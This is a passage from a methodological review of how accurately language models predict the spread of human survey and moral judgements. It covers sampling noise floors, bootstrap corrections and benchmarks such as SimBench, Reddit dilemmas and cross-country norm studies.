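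A biased human sample may still be better than a simulated one. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six language models with the World Values Survey and found that even very small or demographically skewed groups of respondents came closer to the full survey than the models did. The human groups had an advantage because they answered the same questions in the same survey. Still, on this evidence, a researcher who can afford 50 interviews should probably not replace them with a model.

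### Comparing people with people

Researchers can avoid formulas by measuring the distance between two human samples and comparing the model's distance with it. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, did this for three American surveys. They randomly split each survey's respondents into two equal groups and repeatedly sampled half of one group (155 to 321 people). They compared each sample with two others of the same size, one drawn from the other group and one made up of simulated answers.

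Their main measure was the error in the correlations between questions, for example whether people who support one policy also support another. No simple formula gives the floor for this kind of measure, so the human comparison is especially useful. On the first survey, the error was 1.68 for their preferred simulation and 1.10 between the two human samples. A perfect simulation would therefore still show about two thirds as much error. On the third survey, the figures were 0.57 and 0.26, so the simulation had proportionally more room to improve.

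The comparison is fair only if the forecast has as much sampling noise as the human sample it is compared with. It does when the forecast comes from simulated people who each give one answer. A model that states percentages has no such noise, so a perfect one should beat the human sample by a factor of about 1.4.

Splitting one group in two makes the standard easier still, because each half is only half as large. Two halves of 50 are on average twice as far apart as a perfect stated forecast would be from all 100 people. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used this kind of split, and the halves had an average total variation distance of 0.079 for groups with one trait, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. GPT-4o-mini's errors were 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269. It looks as if noise accounts for the whole increase in error, but halving the human figures leaves a rise of only 0.034 to set against the model's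 0.057. (They could split only groups of at least 40, so the floor for all the groups was somewhat higher than this.)

The two human samples must also differ only by chance. If both come from the same online panel, they share its bias, and the comparison will not reveal it. Random halves of a clustered survey have a related problem, since both contain people from the same villages. Assigning each village to a single half would give a more accurate floor.

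### Intervals and corrections

A bootstrap interval shows how precise a measured distance is. The researcher draws n people from the n respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the distance. The researcher repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Czolgowski and Iyasele resampled each group 1,000 times. Their intervals were about 0.30 wide for the smallest groups and less than 0.05 wide for groups with over 300 people.

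They then chose the five worst-predicted groups for each model by the lower end of the interval. This avoids singling out a group because of a few unusual respondents, but it makes large groups more likely to be chosen. If the intervals are symmetrical, a group of ten with a distance of 0.45 has a lower limit of 0.30, while a group of 300 with a distance of 0.36 has a lower limit of about 0.335. The larger group ranks as worse predicted, even though the smaller group has the larger estimated distance. Small groups could therefore miss out on improvements meant for the worst-predicted groups.

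The bootstrap assumes that the sample resembles the population, which is doubtful for ten people on a ten-point scale. An answer that none of them gave can never appear in a resample. Resampling also adds noise to the noise already in the survey. For a perfect forecast and 50 respondents, the measured Jensen-Shannon distance would be about 0.18 and the resampled distances about 0.25, so the bootstrap interval can lie well above the true distance of zero.

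Because resampling adds noise a second time, it can also be used to correct for the sampling noise already in the measured divergence. The average resampled divergence minus the measured divergence estimates how much the noise adds, and the researcher can subtract that amount from the measured divergence. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) points out that this correction is possible for Jensen-Shannon divergence because that divergence is always finite.

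*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows how the same problem distorts comparisons among many groups. If a model is right 70% of the time for every group, and each group has 50 members, its measured accuracy will still vary between groups with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Bootstrapping raises that to about 9 points. Lum and colleagues subtract the noise from both sampling and bootstrapping. In a dataset on income, differences in a model's accuracy between groups were significant under the usual measures but not after this correction.

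Subtracting the expected sampling noise works well for squared errors. If a forecast is q and the share in a survey of n people is p̂, then (q − p̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) equals the true squared error on average, even for small groups. Researchers should keep any negative values when averaging.

Subtracting the noise floor from total variation distance can overcorrect. Suppose 70% of people in each of two groups approve of an act and a model predicts 50% for both, an error of 20 points. The noise floor is 5.2 points for a group of 50 and 1.2 points for a group of 1,000. But when the model is this wrong, chance makes the measured error too large about as often as too small, so it averages 20 points in both groups. Subtracting the floor leaves 14.8 points for the smaller group and 18.8 for the larger one, so the model wrongly appears more accurate for the smaller group.

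This matters for the Republican atheists, whose raw error was 0.277. Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute 0.099 of that to noise, leaving 0.178, less than for typical groups. They acknowledge that the method overcorrects where real error is large. Across all groups, the corrected errors were slightly lower for rare combinations, possibly because of this overcorrection. The comparison among groups of at least 100 respondents is more convincing because it needs no subtraction.

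### Tests of equality

A statistical test checks whether a distance is larger than chance alone would plausibly produce. For a perfect forecast over k possible answers, 8n times the Jensen-Shannon divergence in natural units approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This follows from the classical result for Pearson's goodness-of-fit statistic, which *Nonparametric likelihood-free inference with Jensen-Shannon divergence for simulator-based models with categorical output* (2022) also uses. With ten answers, this statistic exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. A test at that level would reject a forecast at a distance above 0.25 with 50 respondents, or above 0.055 with 1,000.

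A model can therefore pass the test for a small group with an error that would make it fail for a large one. Counting failed tests thus makes models look better on minorities, while raw distances make them look worse. Passing a test with 50 respondents is very weak evidence that a forecast is right. In simulations by Karasan and Hekimoğlu, a test based on Jensen-Shannon divergence detected a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in only 27% of trials with 200 observations per sample, compared with 97% with 1,000.

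Hong and colleagues found rejection rates of at least 75% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, far above the 5% that a perfect forecast would produce. Their permutation test does not need the chi-square approximation, so rare answers are less of a problem, but it assumes that all the answers are independent and come from the same distribution. Weighting and clustering break this assumption and can cause too many rejections, though probably not enough to explain rates this high.

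Choosing between two specific forecasts takes fewer people than one might expect. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, prove that if one of two known distributions is exactly right, this many independent answers are enough to identify it with an error rate of at most ε:

n = ln(1/ε) / (0.693 × d)

where d is the divergence between the two distributions in bits. The equal-shares forecast for abortion in Greece is at a distance of 0.23 from the survey, so d is about 0.053. With an error rate of 5%, about 80 respondents would be enough to tell the two apart. Distinguishing forecasts 0.05 apart could take about 1,700.

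These figures assume that the researcher compares the total log loss of the two forecasts. Counting how many answers each forecast gave the higher probability wastes information, because a small difference in probability counts as much as a large one. With counting, the corresponding guarantee for two distributions 0.2 apart requires about 3,700 respondents instead of 108. In practice both forecasts will be somewhat wrong, so the comparison shows only which is closer by log loss.

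### Pooling questions and borrowing from other groups

When a group is too small to measure a forecast's error reliably on one question, a researcher can average the error over many. If a group of 50 answers 100 questions, the average error varies much less than the error on a single question. But averaging does not remove the floor, and even a perfect forecast would have an average Jensen-Shannon distance of about 0.18. The researcher therefore has to correct for the floor before comparing groups of different sizes.

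Pooling also helps less when the same people answer every question. If a sample of 50 happens to include too many religious people, its verdicts on abortion, divorce and euthanasia may all be too strict, and adding questions will not cancel the error.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) pooled up to 300 questions to measure the distances between 169 groups, each defined by two traits and containing at least 30 respondents. The pattern of distances was very consistent, with a split-half reliability of 0.985 to 0.994. Part of that consistency could come from group size, since small groups tend to look far from every other group whichever questions are used. Even a reliable average is weak evidence about a single verdict, because two groups may be close on most subjects and far apart on abortion.

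Multilevel models keep the questions separate and borrow information from other people instead. A typical model predicts a group's answer from its members' traits and then moves the prediction towards what the group actually said. The weight on the group's own average is:

weight = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual answers, and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages around the predictions. Suppose σ is 3 points on a ten-point scale and τ is 0.5. A group of 350 gets a weight of 0.91, while a group of 15 gets only 0.29. If both groups' true averages are one point stricter than predicted from their traits, the model's estimates will on average be 0.91 of a point stricter than predicted for the large group and 0.29 for the small one.

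Borrowing works when the effects of traits roughly add up. Suppose 50% of a population approve of an act, as do 60% of people with one trait and 45% of people with another. The simplest prediction for people with both traits is 60 + 45 − 50, or 55%. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this rule on the Pew data, using single-trait figures from one half of the respondents to predict the answers of two-trait groups in the other half. The average total variation distance between the predictions and the groups' answers was 0.106, compared with 0.134 between random halves of the same groups. They recommend requiring simulated samples to beat multilevel regression with poststratification, which also weights the groups by their size in the population.

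Their result covers American survey questions from 2017 to 2021, and an average over many subjects could hide exceptions. A group might have a distinct view of euthanasia, for example, because of a teaching that matters only to members who share both traits. The simple rule would miss this difference, and a multilevel model would shrink it most in the smallest groups. The choice of neighbours also matters. Robbani chose them by how similarly a language model represented the groups internally, but only 35 to 48% of each group's five nearest neighbours were also among its five nearest in the survey. An attempt to borrow information this way failed.

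Borrowing can also distort a test of compression, which depends on how much groups truly differ. In the example with groups of 15, the true averages vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The survey averages vary by 0.92 because noise adds to the spread, while the multilevel estimates vary by only 0.27. A model that reproduced the true differences exactly would seem to make groups far too alike when compared with the survey averages, and nearly twice as different as they should be when compared with the multilevel estimates. The researcher can instead use the multilevel model's estimate of τ, or subtract the noise from the survey variance, as *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) does for differences between societies. Either method can estimate how much the groups differ overall, even when it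 can't reliably identify which small group is the exception.

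## Benchmark tests: predicting how opinion divides on single questions

Most language models' predictions differ from survey results by much more than noise in the human data can explain. The main evidence comes from three benchmarks: 144 moral scenarios that Americans rated, 1,618 personal dilemmas from Reddit, and SimBench, which combines 20 datasets. The models in these tests predict average ratings fairly well, but they predict how many people disagree much less reliably.

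### Average ratings

Dillion and colleagues wrote a new version of each of 72 published moral scenarios, changing details such as how much harm the act caused or whether it was intentional. The four models' correlations with people's average ratings ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 overall. They were 0.97 to 0.98 for the published scenarios, which the models may have seen in training, and 0.89 to 0.95 for the new ones. The models' average error was only 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.20.

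Dillion and colleagues found that the average ratings of two random halves of the respondents differed by 0.23 points on the nine-point scale, so a perfect forecaster would miss the full sample's averages by about 0.12 points. The models' typical errors were much larger, at about one point for GPT-5 (mean squared error 1.00) and about three quarters of a point for Qwen-3-32B (0.57).

These errors are easier to judge when compared with the error from averaging a few people's ratings. Individual ratings of a scenario had a standard deviation of about 1.35, so one random American's rating has a mean squared error of about 1.8 as a forecast of the average. The error falls to about 0.9 for the average of two people and about 0.6 for the average of three. GPT-5's rating was about as accurate as the average of two random Americans, and Qwen's was about as accurate as the average of three, which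 is less impressive than a correlation of 0.97 suggests.

### Five elicitation methods

Dillion and colleagues also compared five ways of obtaining a full distribution. One was repeated sampling, with 500 answers per question, and another used percentages stated by the model. In the "mean + SD" method, the model estimates only the average and standard deviation of people's answers. The researchers then draw 1,000 answers from a bell curve with those values, cut off at the ends of the scale. In an expanded version, the model also describes the curve's shape, including any second peak. The hybrid method averages the stated percentages with the mean + SD distribution.

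The table shows the average results for four models on the moral scenarios, and those for GPT-4.1 on 36 family-values questions, with answers pooled across 32 countries. (The survey had 38 such questions, but two asked for a number instead of offering a fixed scale.)

| Method | Scenarios: total variation | Scenarios: Wasserstein (steps) | Scenarios: Jensen-Shannon | Family values: total variation | Family values: Wasserstein (steps) | Family values: Jensen-Shannon |
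|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Mean + SD | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Expanded | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Stated percentages | 0.42 | 1.32 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Hybrid | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The Jensen-Shannon distances almost certainly use natural logarithms. GPT-3.5's repeated sampling had a distance of 0.56 and a total variation of 0.65, a combination that is impossible in base 2. In base 2, all the distances would be about a fifth larger.

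Repeated sampling did very badly, probably worse than a forecast that uses no knowledge of people. Such a forecast would give all nine ratings equal shares, and its total variation distance from a bell-shaped set of answers with the typical spread would be about 0.40. Part of the problem in the scenario test was the prompt, which asked for the model's own rating, while the other methods asked about people's ratings. The family-values test was fairer because its prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected participant, but repeated sampling still came last on all three measures.

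#### Where the measures disagree

On the scenarios, stated percentages were more accurate than repeated sampling by total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance, but less accurate by Wasserstein distance. Repeated sampling tends to concentrate the answers on one or two points, which Wasserstein distance penalises only lightly if those points are near people's average. The weaker models' stated percentages were more spread out, but apparently put too many people far from their actual answers. Qwen had the worst Wasserstein distance of any model and method, at 1.92 steps, and gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

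The best method also depended on the model and the measure:

| Model and test | Best by total variation | Best by Jensen-Shannon | Best by Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, scenarios | Percentages and hybrid (tie) | Percentages and hybrid (tie) | Percentages and hybrid (tie) |
| GPT-4o-mini, scenarios | Hybrid | Hybrid and mean + SD (tie) | Mean + SD |
| GPT-3.5, scenarios | Mean + SD | Mean + SD | Mean + SD |
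| Qwen-3-32B, scenarios | Mean + SD | Mean + SD | Expanded |
| GPT-4.1, family values | Percentages | Percentages | Hybrid |

Some of these wins are tiny. GPT-4.1's hybrid forecast beat its stated percentages by 0.01 steps but did worse on total variation by 0.04. Stated percentages are a reasonable default for the strongest models in the study.

The mean + SD method is particularly weak on divided moral questions, because a bell curve has only one peak. Suppose a model gave the exact average and standard deviation of the Greek answers on abortion in 2017 (4.6 and 2.9). The method would predict that 4% of Greeks answered "never", when 25% did. Its total variation distance would be 0.29, worse than the 0.24 for equal shares, but its Wasserstein distance would be better, at 0.7 steps against 0.9. A researcher who used only Wasserstein distance might not notice that the forecast missed most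 of the people who reject abortion outright.

#### How good is the best method?

GPT-5's stated percentages had a total variation distance of 0.27 from people's actual answers on the scenarios. If those answers are bell-shaped with the typical spread, a poll of about a dozen random Americans would come equally close. GPT-4.1's distance of 0.13 on the family questions, which have fewer answer options, is about what a poll of 35 people would get. The family answers were also easier to predict because they were pooled across all 32 countries, so the model did not have to know how any one country differs from the rest. For single countries, GPT-4.1's distance with its best method ranged from 0.15 in India to 0.32 in Taiwan. Each country's survey had at least about 1,000 respondents, so sampling noise accounts for only about 0.02 or 0.03 of each distance.

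GPT-5's percentages were closer to the actual split in people's verdicts for the published scenarios (0.23) than for the new ones (0.31). People disagreed to about the same extent on both sets, so GPT-5 may have done better on the published scenarios because it had seen them in training.

Dillion and colleagues also tried personas with Llama 3.3 70B, giving it the age, sex, religion, education and other details of 500 real respondents in each country. On the pooled family questions, the personas had a total variation distance of 0.37, better than repeated sampling (0.55) but worse than stated percentages (0.24). Their answers correlated at only 0.28 with those of the real individuals. Success in predicting a population's answers implies little about success with individuals. Llama predicted average answers better for India than for any of the other 31 countries, but its Indian personas were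 also the furthest from the people they imitated.

Hu and colleagues found a similar advantage for stated percentages, which scored higher than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model they tested. The token probabilities often scored far worse than a prediction that gave every answer an equal share. Low scores in studies that use token probabilities or repeated sampling may therefore reflect the elicitation method more than the model's knowledge.

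### Questions that confuse people

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder and colleagues (2025) argued that models respond to familiar phrases instead of meaning. They changed the meaning of 30 of the published scenarios by altering a few words, and found that the models' ratings were then further from people's. Some of the new versions were strange. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in.

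Dillion and colleagues asked people how confusing the strange scenarios were. The average rating was 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals and 1.58 for Dillion and colleagues' own new versions. People also disagreed more about the strange scenarios, with a standard deviation of 1.66 compared with 1.30. The models' errors were 1.08 points larger on the strange versions than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63 points, and adjusting for disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

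Dillion and colleagues conclude that unstable human answers probably explain much of the gap, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests because it comes from only 30 pairs of scenarios. The confidence interval for the adjusted gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which includes both no gap and the whole original gap. Sampling noise in the human averages is too small to explain the gap, since even with only 30 raters per scenario it would add at most about 0.05 points to a model's error. The models did predict these ratings worse, but it is uncertain whether that matters, since few researchers need to know how people judge acts such as closing a door on a mosquito.

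Models can also estimate how confusing people will find a question. GPT-5's estimates correlated at 0.81 with people's own ratings of the scenarios, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 for GPT-3.5. A survey designer could use such estimates to find unclear questions before paying for interviews.

### Confidence

A large forecasting error is less harmful if the model also reports low confidence, but the confidence of the models in this study was rarely a useful guide to their error. GPT-5's confidence in its rating was almost unrelated to its error, as described earlier. GPT-3.5 made somewhat smaller errors when it was more confident (a correlation of −0.21), but GPT-4o-mini made larger ones (0.20). On the pooled family questions, Llama was more accurate when it was more confident (−0.39) and GPT-4.1 was less accurate (0.35), though these two correlations are based on only 36 questions.

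The models' confidence was more closely related to how much people disagreed. GPT-5 was less confident about divisive scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between its confidence and the standard deviation of people's ratings. It was also less confident where its stated percentages were further from people's answers (−0.39 for total variation). But GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern (0.28), and GPT-4o-mini showed none. This is an indirect test because the prompt asked how confident the model was in its own moral rating, not in its forecast of the distribution. Asking about the forecast might work better.

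For now, to judge how far to trust a forecast, users should test the model on similar questions with known answers. To predict whether people will disagree, they should ask the model about disagreement rather than about its confidence, because GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation tracked the real values more closely than its confidence did.

### Dilemmas from Reddit

The Moral Dilemma Dataset contains disputes from everyday life, such as whether someone with two children should help pay for a brother's graduate school. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected them for *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, or 32 per dilemma. Each judgement classifies the narrator's behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable.

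Models might recognise posts from the forum, so Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell every dilemma in neutral language and kept only the 7% of retellings that it never identified as coming from the forum. For each dilemma, they asked each of ten models for as many verdicts as there were human judgements. They measured the error as the difference between the model's and the humans' shares of "acceptable" verdicts, which is the total variation distance.

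GPT models had an average error of 0.25 and Claude models 0.28. A "council", which drew each answer from a randomly chosen model, had the lowest average error, 0.22. Errors were small where commenters nearly all agreed and rose steadily as consensus fell. Where commenters were almost evenly divided, the average error was about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.30 for the council. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgements only when consensus is high.

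#### What the rising error shows

A model that always backed the majority would produce the same pattern mechanically. If 95% of commenters find an act acceptable and the model says so every time, its error is 0.05. If only 55% do, its error is 0.45, even though it has again picked the right side. The table compares three simple forecasters with a perfect one:

| Share of commenters on the majority side | Always 100% for the majority | Always 75% for the majority | Always 50/50 | Perfect forecaster, 32 answers from people and 32 from the model |
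|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Average, all levels equally common | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The last column shows the error that sampling noise alone produces. When opinion is evenly split, noise produces an error of 0.10 and the GPT models' error is 0.34, so noise explains only a small part of theirs.

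Whether error rises or falls with consensus therefore depends mostly on how lopsided the forecasts are. A forecaster who knows nothing about the dilemmas and always predicts 50/50 does best on the most divided ones. When people split evenly, an average error of 0.34 means that the models' answers divided about 84 to 16. The models were too one-sided on these dilemmas, but the error doesn't show whether they distinguished divisive dilemmas from others. A researcher could test this by checking whether the models' answers were more evenly divided on these dilemmas than on those where people agreed.

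The models' average errors reflect worse on them than the trend does. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, reports that the dilemmas were spread fairly evenly over the levels of consensus. On such a set, forecasting 50/50 for every dilemma would give an error of about 0.25, the same as the GPT models. A forecaster who knew only which side had the majority, and always gave it 75%, would have half that error.

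This result may reflect the use of repeated sampling more than the models themselves. In the scenario and family-values tests, repeated sampling did worse than asking for percentages. A simple check would be to ask each model what share of commenters would find the act acceptable.

People and models also read different texts, since commenters judged the original posts and the models judged GPT-4o-mini's retellings. Russo and colleagues found that people answered factual questions about the story in much the same way whichever version they had read. But a retelling can keep all the facts and still make the narrator sound more or less sympathetic. Collecting new human verdicts on the retellings would remove this doubt.

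The preprint reports that models usually defaulted to "acceptable" on the most divided dilemmas, and that 63% of comments supported the narrator while 27% did not. The published paper reverses these percentages. The order affects how to interpret the default, because a model that always answered "acceptable" would usually agree with the majority if the preprint's figures are correct, but not if the published paper's are.

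#### Adding human values to the prompt

Russo and colleagues also tried to make the models' verdicts more varied. They extracted the values, such as autonomy and honesty, that people and models mentioned in their explanations, and grouped them into 60 types. The ten most common types made up 82% of the values in the models' explanations but only 35% in people's. For each new answer, they told the model to judge the dilemma using a few values drawn at random in proportion to how often people mentioned them on that topic.

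This reduced the average error from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. On 300 new dilemmas, the error fell from 0.24 to 0.11. The error of 0.05 is hard to explain, because even a perfect forecaster should have an average error of about 0.10 when opinion is evenly split and 32 human answers are compared with 32 from the model. The divided dilemmas may have had many more comments than average, or the model's answers may have varied less than independent ones would.

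The method also may not help a model identify which dilemmas are divisive. Random values make any model's answers more mixed, which reduces its error wherever people are divided. A useful comparison would be a forecast that moves the council's percentages towards 50/50 by a fixed proportion.

#### Are the comments independent verdicts?

The noise calculations assume that each commenter decides independently. Russo and colleagues used only direct replies to the post, which excludes arguments between commenters, but those who reply directly may still have read earlier comments. If early comments influence later ones, the effective sample shrinks, as it does when survey respondents are neighbours. With a correlation of 0.05 between any two comments on the same post, 32 comments would be equivalent to only about 12 independent verdicts. The expected gap for a perfect forecaster at an even split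 would then rise from 0.10 to 0.13.

Commenters' influence on one another can also change the result. If the first few happen to condemn the narrator and others follow, a dilemma that would divide people 60/40 in private might end up at 90/10. Another group of readers might have gone the other way, so no forecaster could predict the outcome from the text alone. The dilemma would still count as having high consensus.

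People also choose whether to comment. Someone who agrees with the top reply may vote for it instead of repeating it, while someone who is angry may write a reply anyway. The comments therefore show the verdicts of those who chose to answer, in one English-speaking forum. To measure how much this matters, researchers could show the same posts to a random sample of people who cannot see the replies.

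### SimBench

SimBench's 20 datasets cover far more than moral verdicts. They include the Moral Machine, in which people decide whom a self-driving car should save, along with opinion surveys, personality tests and gambling choices. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models, the newest from spring 2025. One part of SimBench has 7,167 questions answered by broad populations, and another has 6,343 cases about groups defined by one trait, such as an age range.

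The score compares a forecast with equal shares. If P is the distribution of human answers, Q the forecast and U equal shares for every answer, then:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction of equal shares scores 0. When people are evenly divided, TV(P, U) is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so Hu and colleagues replace TV(P, U) with its average over all the questions in the same dataset. A prediction of equal shares then scores 0 only on average. With a typical denominator of 0.335, it scores −34 on a yes/no question that people answer 95/5, and 100 on one that divides them evenly.

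Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6, most of the models scored below 20, and ten did worse than equal shares. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average total variation distance was 0.19, against 0.35 for equal shares. On a typical question with five answers, its predictions were about as accurate as a poll of 14 people. Giving models more time to reason hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to 39.5, while o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0. Models generally did better on survey questions about opinions than on choices such as those in the Moral Machine.

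#### Why nobody can score 100

The noise floor puts a score of 100 out of reach. Suppose opinion on a question with five answers divides 50, 23.5, 12, 8.5 and 6%, which is as far from equal shares as the average question in the benchmark's main part. With 100 respondents, a perfect forecaster's total variation distance would average about 0.07, which gives a score of 79. The score would be 88 with 300 respondents and 93 with 1,000. Most of the datasets have a minimum of 100 or 300 respondents per case, but two have a minimum of ten. The highest attainable score for the whole benchmark is therefore probably nearer 90 than 100, still far above 40.8.

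#### Nearer to people or to equal shares?

Hu and colleagues write that the best model's forecasts remain closer to a uniform distribution, meaning equal shares, than to the human answers. A score of 40.8 does not establish this, because the formula never measures the distance between the forecast and equal shares. Suppose 80% of people approve of an act. Equal shares are 0.30 away from their answers, so a score of 40 means that the forecast is 0.18 away. Two forecasts fit that description:

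| Forecast for "approve" | Distance from people (80%) | Distance from equal shares (50%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 40 |
| 98% | 0.18 | 0.48 | 40 |

The 62% forecast is too cautious and is closer to an equal split than to people's actual split. The 98% forecast exaggerates the majority and is much closer to people's actual split. On a single question, only a score above 50 shows which of the two a forecast is closer to, because such a forecast must be closer to people's actual split. A forecast scoring below 50 could be closer to either. The distinction between caution and exaggeration matters when improving a model, because correcting excessive caution would make exaggeration worse.

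#### Consensual and divided questions

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common. On questions with strong consensus, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes/no question is a split of about 76/24. On more divided questions, tuning made the forecasts worse.

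The proposed explanation is that tuning teaches a model to concentrate on the single best response, which suits a question with one popular answer but hides disagreement. A statistical analysis partly supports this. The narrower forecasts of tuned models lowered their scores by an estimated 1.7 points, while other effects of tuning, perhaps a better understanding of the instructions, raised them by 6.5.

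As with the Reddit dilemmas, however, much of this pattern can arise even if tuning doesn't change how well a model tells divisive questions from uncontroversial ones. Suppose one forecaster always predicts a 50/50 split and another always gives the majority 90%. The second is more accurate when the majority exceeds 70%, and less accurate when it is smaller. That threshold is close to the 76% at which tuning stopped helping, although neither forecaster distinguishes between questions at all. Hu and colleagues also took token probabilities from the base models but stated percentages from the tuned ones, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

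#### Groups

The top five models did 1.3 to 4.6 points worse when asked about a specific group than when asked the same questions about the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious people are (9.9 points) and smallest for gender (1.2). This is a bad sign for forecasts of moral verdicts, which often depend on religion. Hu and colleagues regard these drops as an upper limit because they chose questions on which groups differ. Smaller samples for the groups might also account for about a point of the drop.

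### People as forecasters

Whether a model's error is large depends partly on how well a person would do. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 555 Americans. Each participant rated the appropriateness of 50 combinations of behaviour and situation, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church, on a scale from 0 to 9. There were 555 combinations in total, and the target for each was the average of its roughly 40 ratings.

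| Model | Average error (points) | Share of participants with a larger error | Share of variance in the averages explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | not given here |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 82% |

The models could answer with decimals, while people had to choose whole numbers. After the models' answers were rounded, GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 participants, and the other models beat 96 to 99%. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the human averages but a larger average error than GPT-4.5, so which model did better again depends on the measure.

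The comparison is less fair than the percentages suggest, because the models were asked to estimate the average rating that Americans would give, while the participants gave their own ratings. Someone who enjoys singing on buses but knows that others hate it would count as a bad forecaster. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they believe the shared norm to be. That is plausible for belching in church but less so for abortion, where people know that many others disagree with them.

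This standard is easy to meet because individual ratings varied widely. The typical standard error of an average was 0.32 points, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2. A typical participant's own rating would therefore be about 1.6 points from the average. Averaging the ratings of six or seven random participants would reduce the error to about 0.68, which matches GPT-4.5's. A perfect forecaster would have an error of about 0.26, so GPT-4.5 had considerable room to improve.

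A fairer test would ask people to predict the average rating, as Strimling and colleagues suggest. For moral verdicts, it should also ask them to predict how the answers will divide, because someone can know the average without knowing how many people reject an act completely. Paying participants for accuracy using a proper scoring rule would give them a reason to report what they expect.

The models also made similar mistakes, and their errors correlated with one another at 0.29 to 0.60. People rated reading in church 6.4 on average, perhaps because they thought of hymn books and scripture, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 predicted an even lower rating. All four models rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did. Shared errors limit how much averaging several models can help, and may explain why the council of models in the Reddit study improved on the best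 single models by only 0.03.

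## Cross-country tests: predicting which societies approve more

Most of the benchmarks above test whether a model can predict which acts people condemn more, such as theft over divorce. A model can do this without being able to predict which societies approve more of a given act, such as whether Greeks accept abortion more readily than Argentinians do. Language models do much worse on this second task when researchers score each question separately.

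### Everyday norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) is the largest such test. Its human data come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated everyday behaviour in 2023 and 2024. The 150 scenarios each combined one of 15 behaviours with one of ten situations, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. Ratings ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate), and a society's average for a scenario was typically based on 54 ratings. Because people rated appropriateness rather than right and wrong, their judgements are close to moral verdicts but not identical.

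Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give each scenario. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers. For each scenario, they then calculated two figures across the societies: compression, and the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages. The table shows these figures averaged over all scenarios, except in the first column, which gives the correlation across scenarios within each society, averaged over the societies.

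| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, for one scenario | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The models distinguished acceptable from unacceptable behaviour well, but they were poor at predicting which societies accept a given behaviour more. They also estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Within a society, their estimates varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much across scenarios as the survey averages did, so they did not underestimate differences in general.

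In the American study described earlier, models came closer to the average rating than nearly every participant did. Across the 90 societies, they came closer than 46% to 82% of a society's respondents did on average, depending on the model. The figure for GPT-5.4 ranged from 2% in one society to 92% in another.

#### Would larger differences be better?

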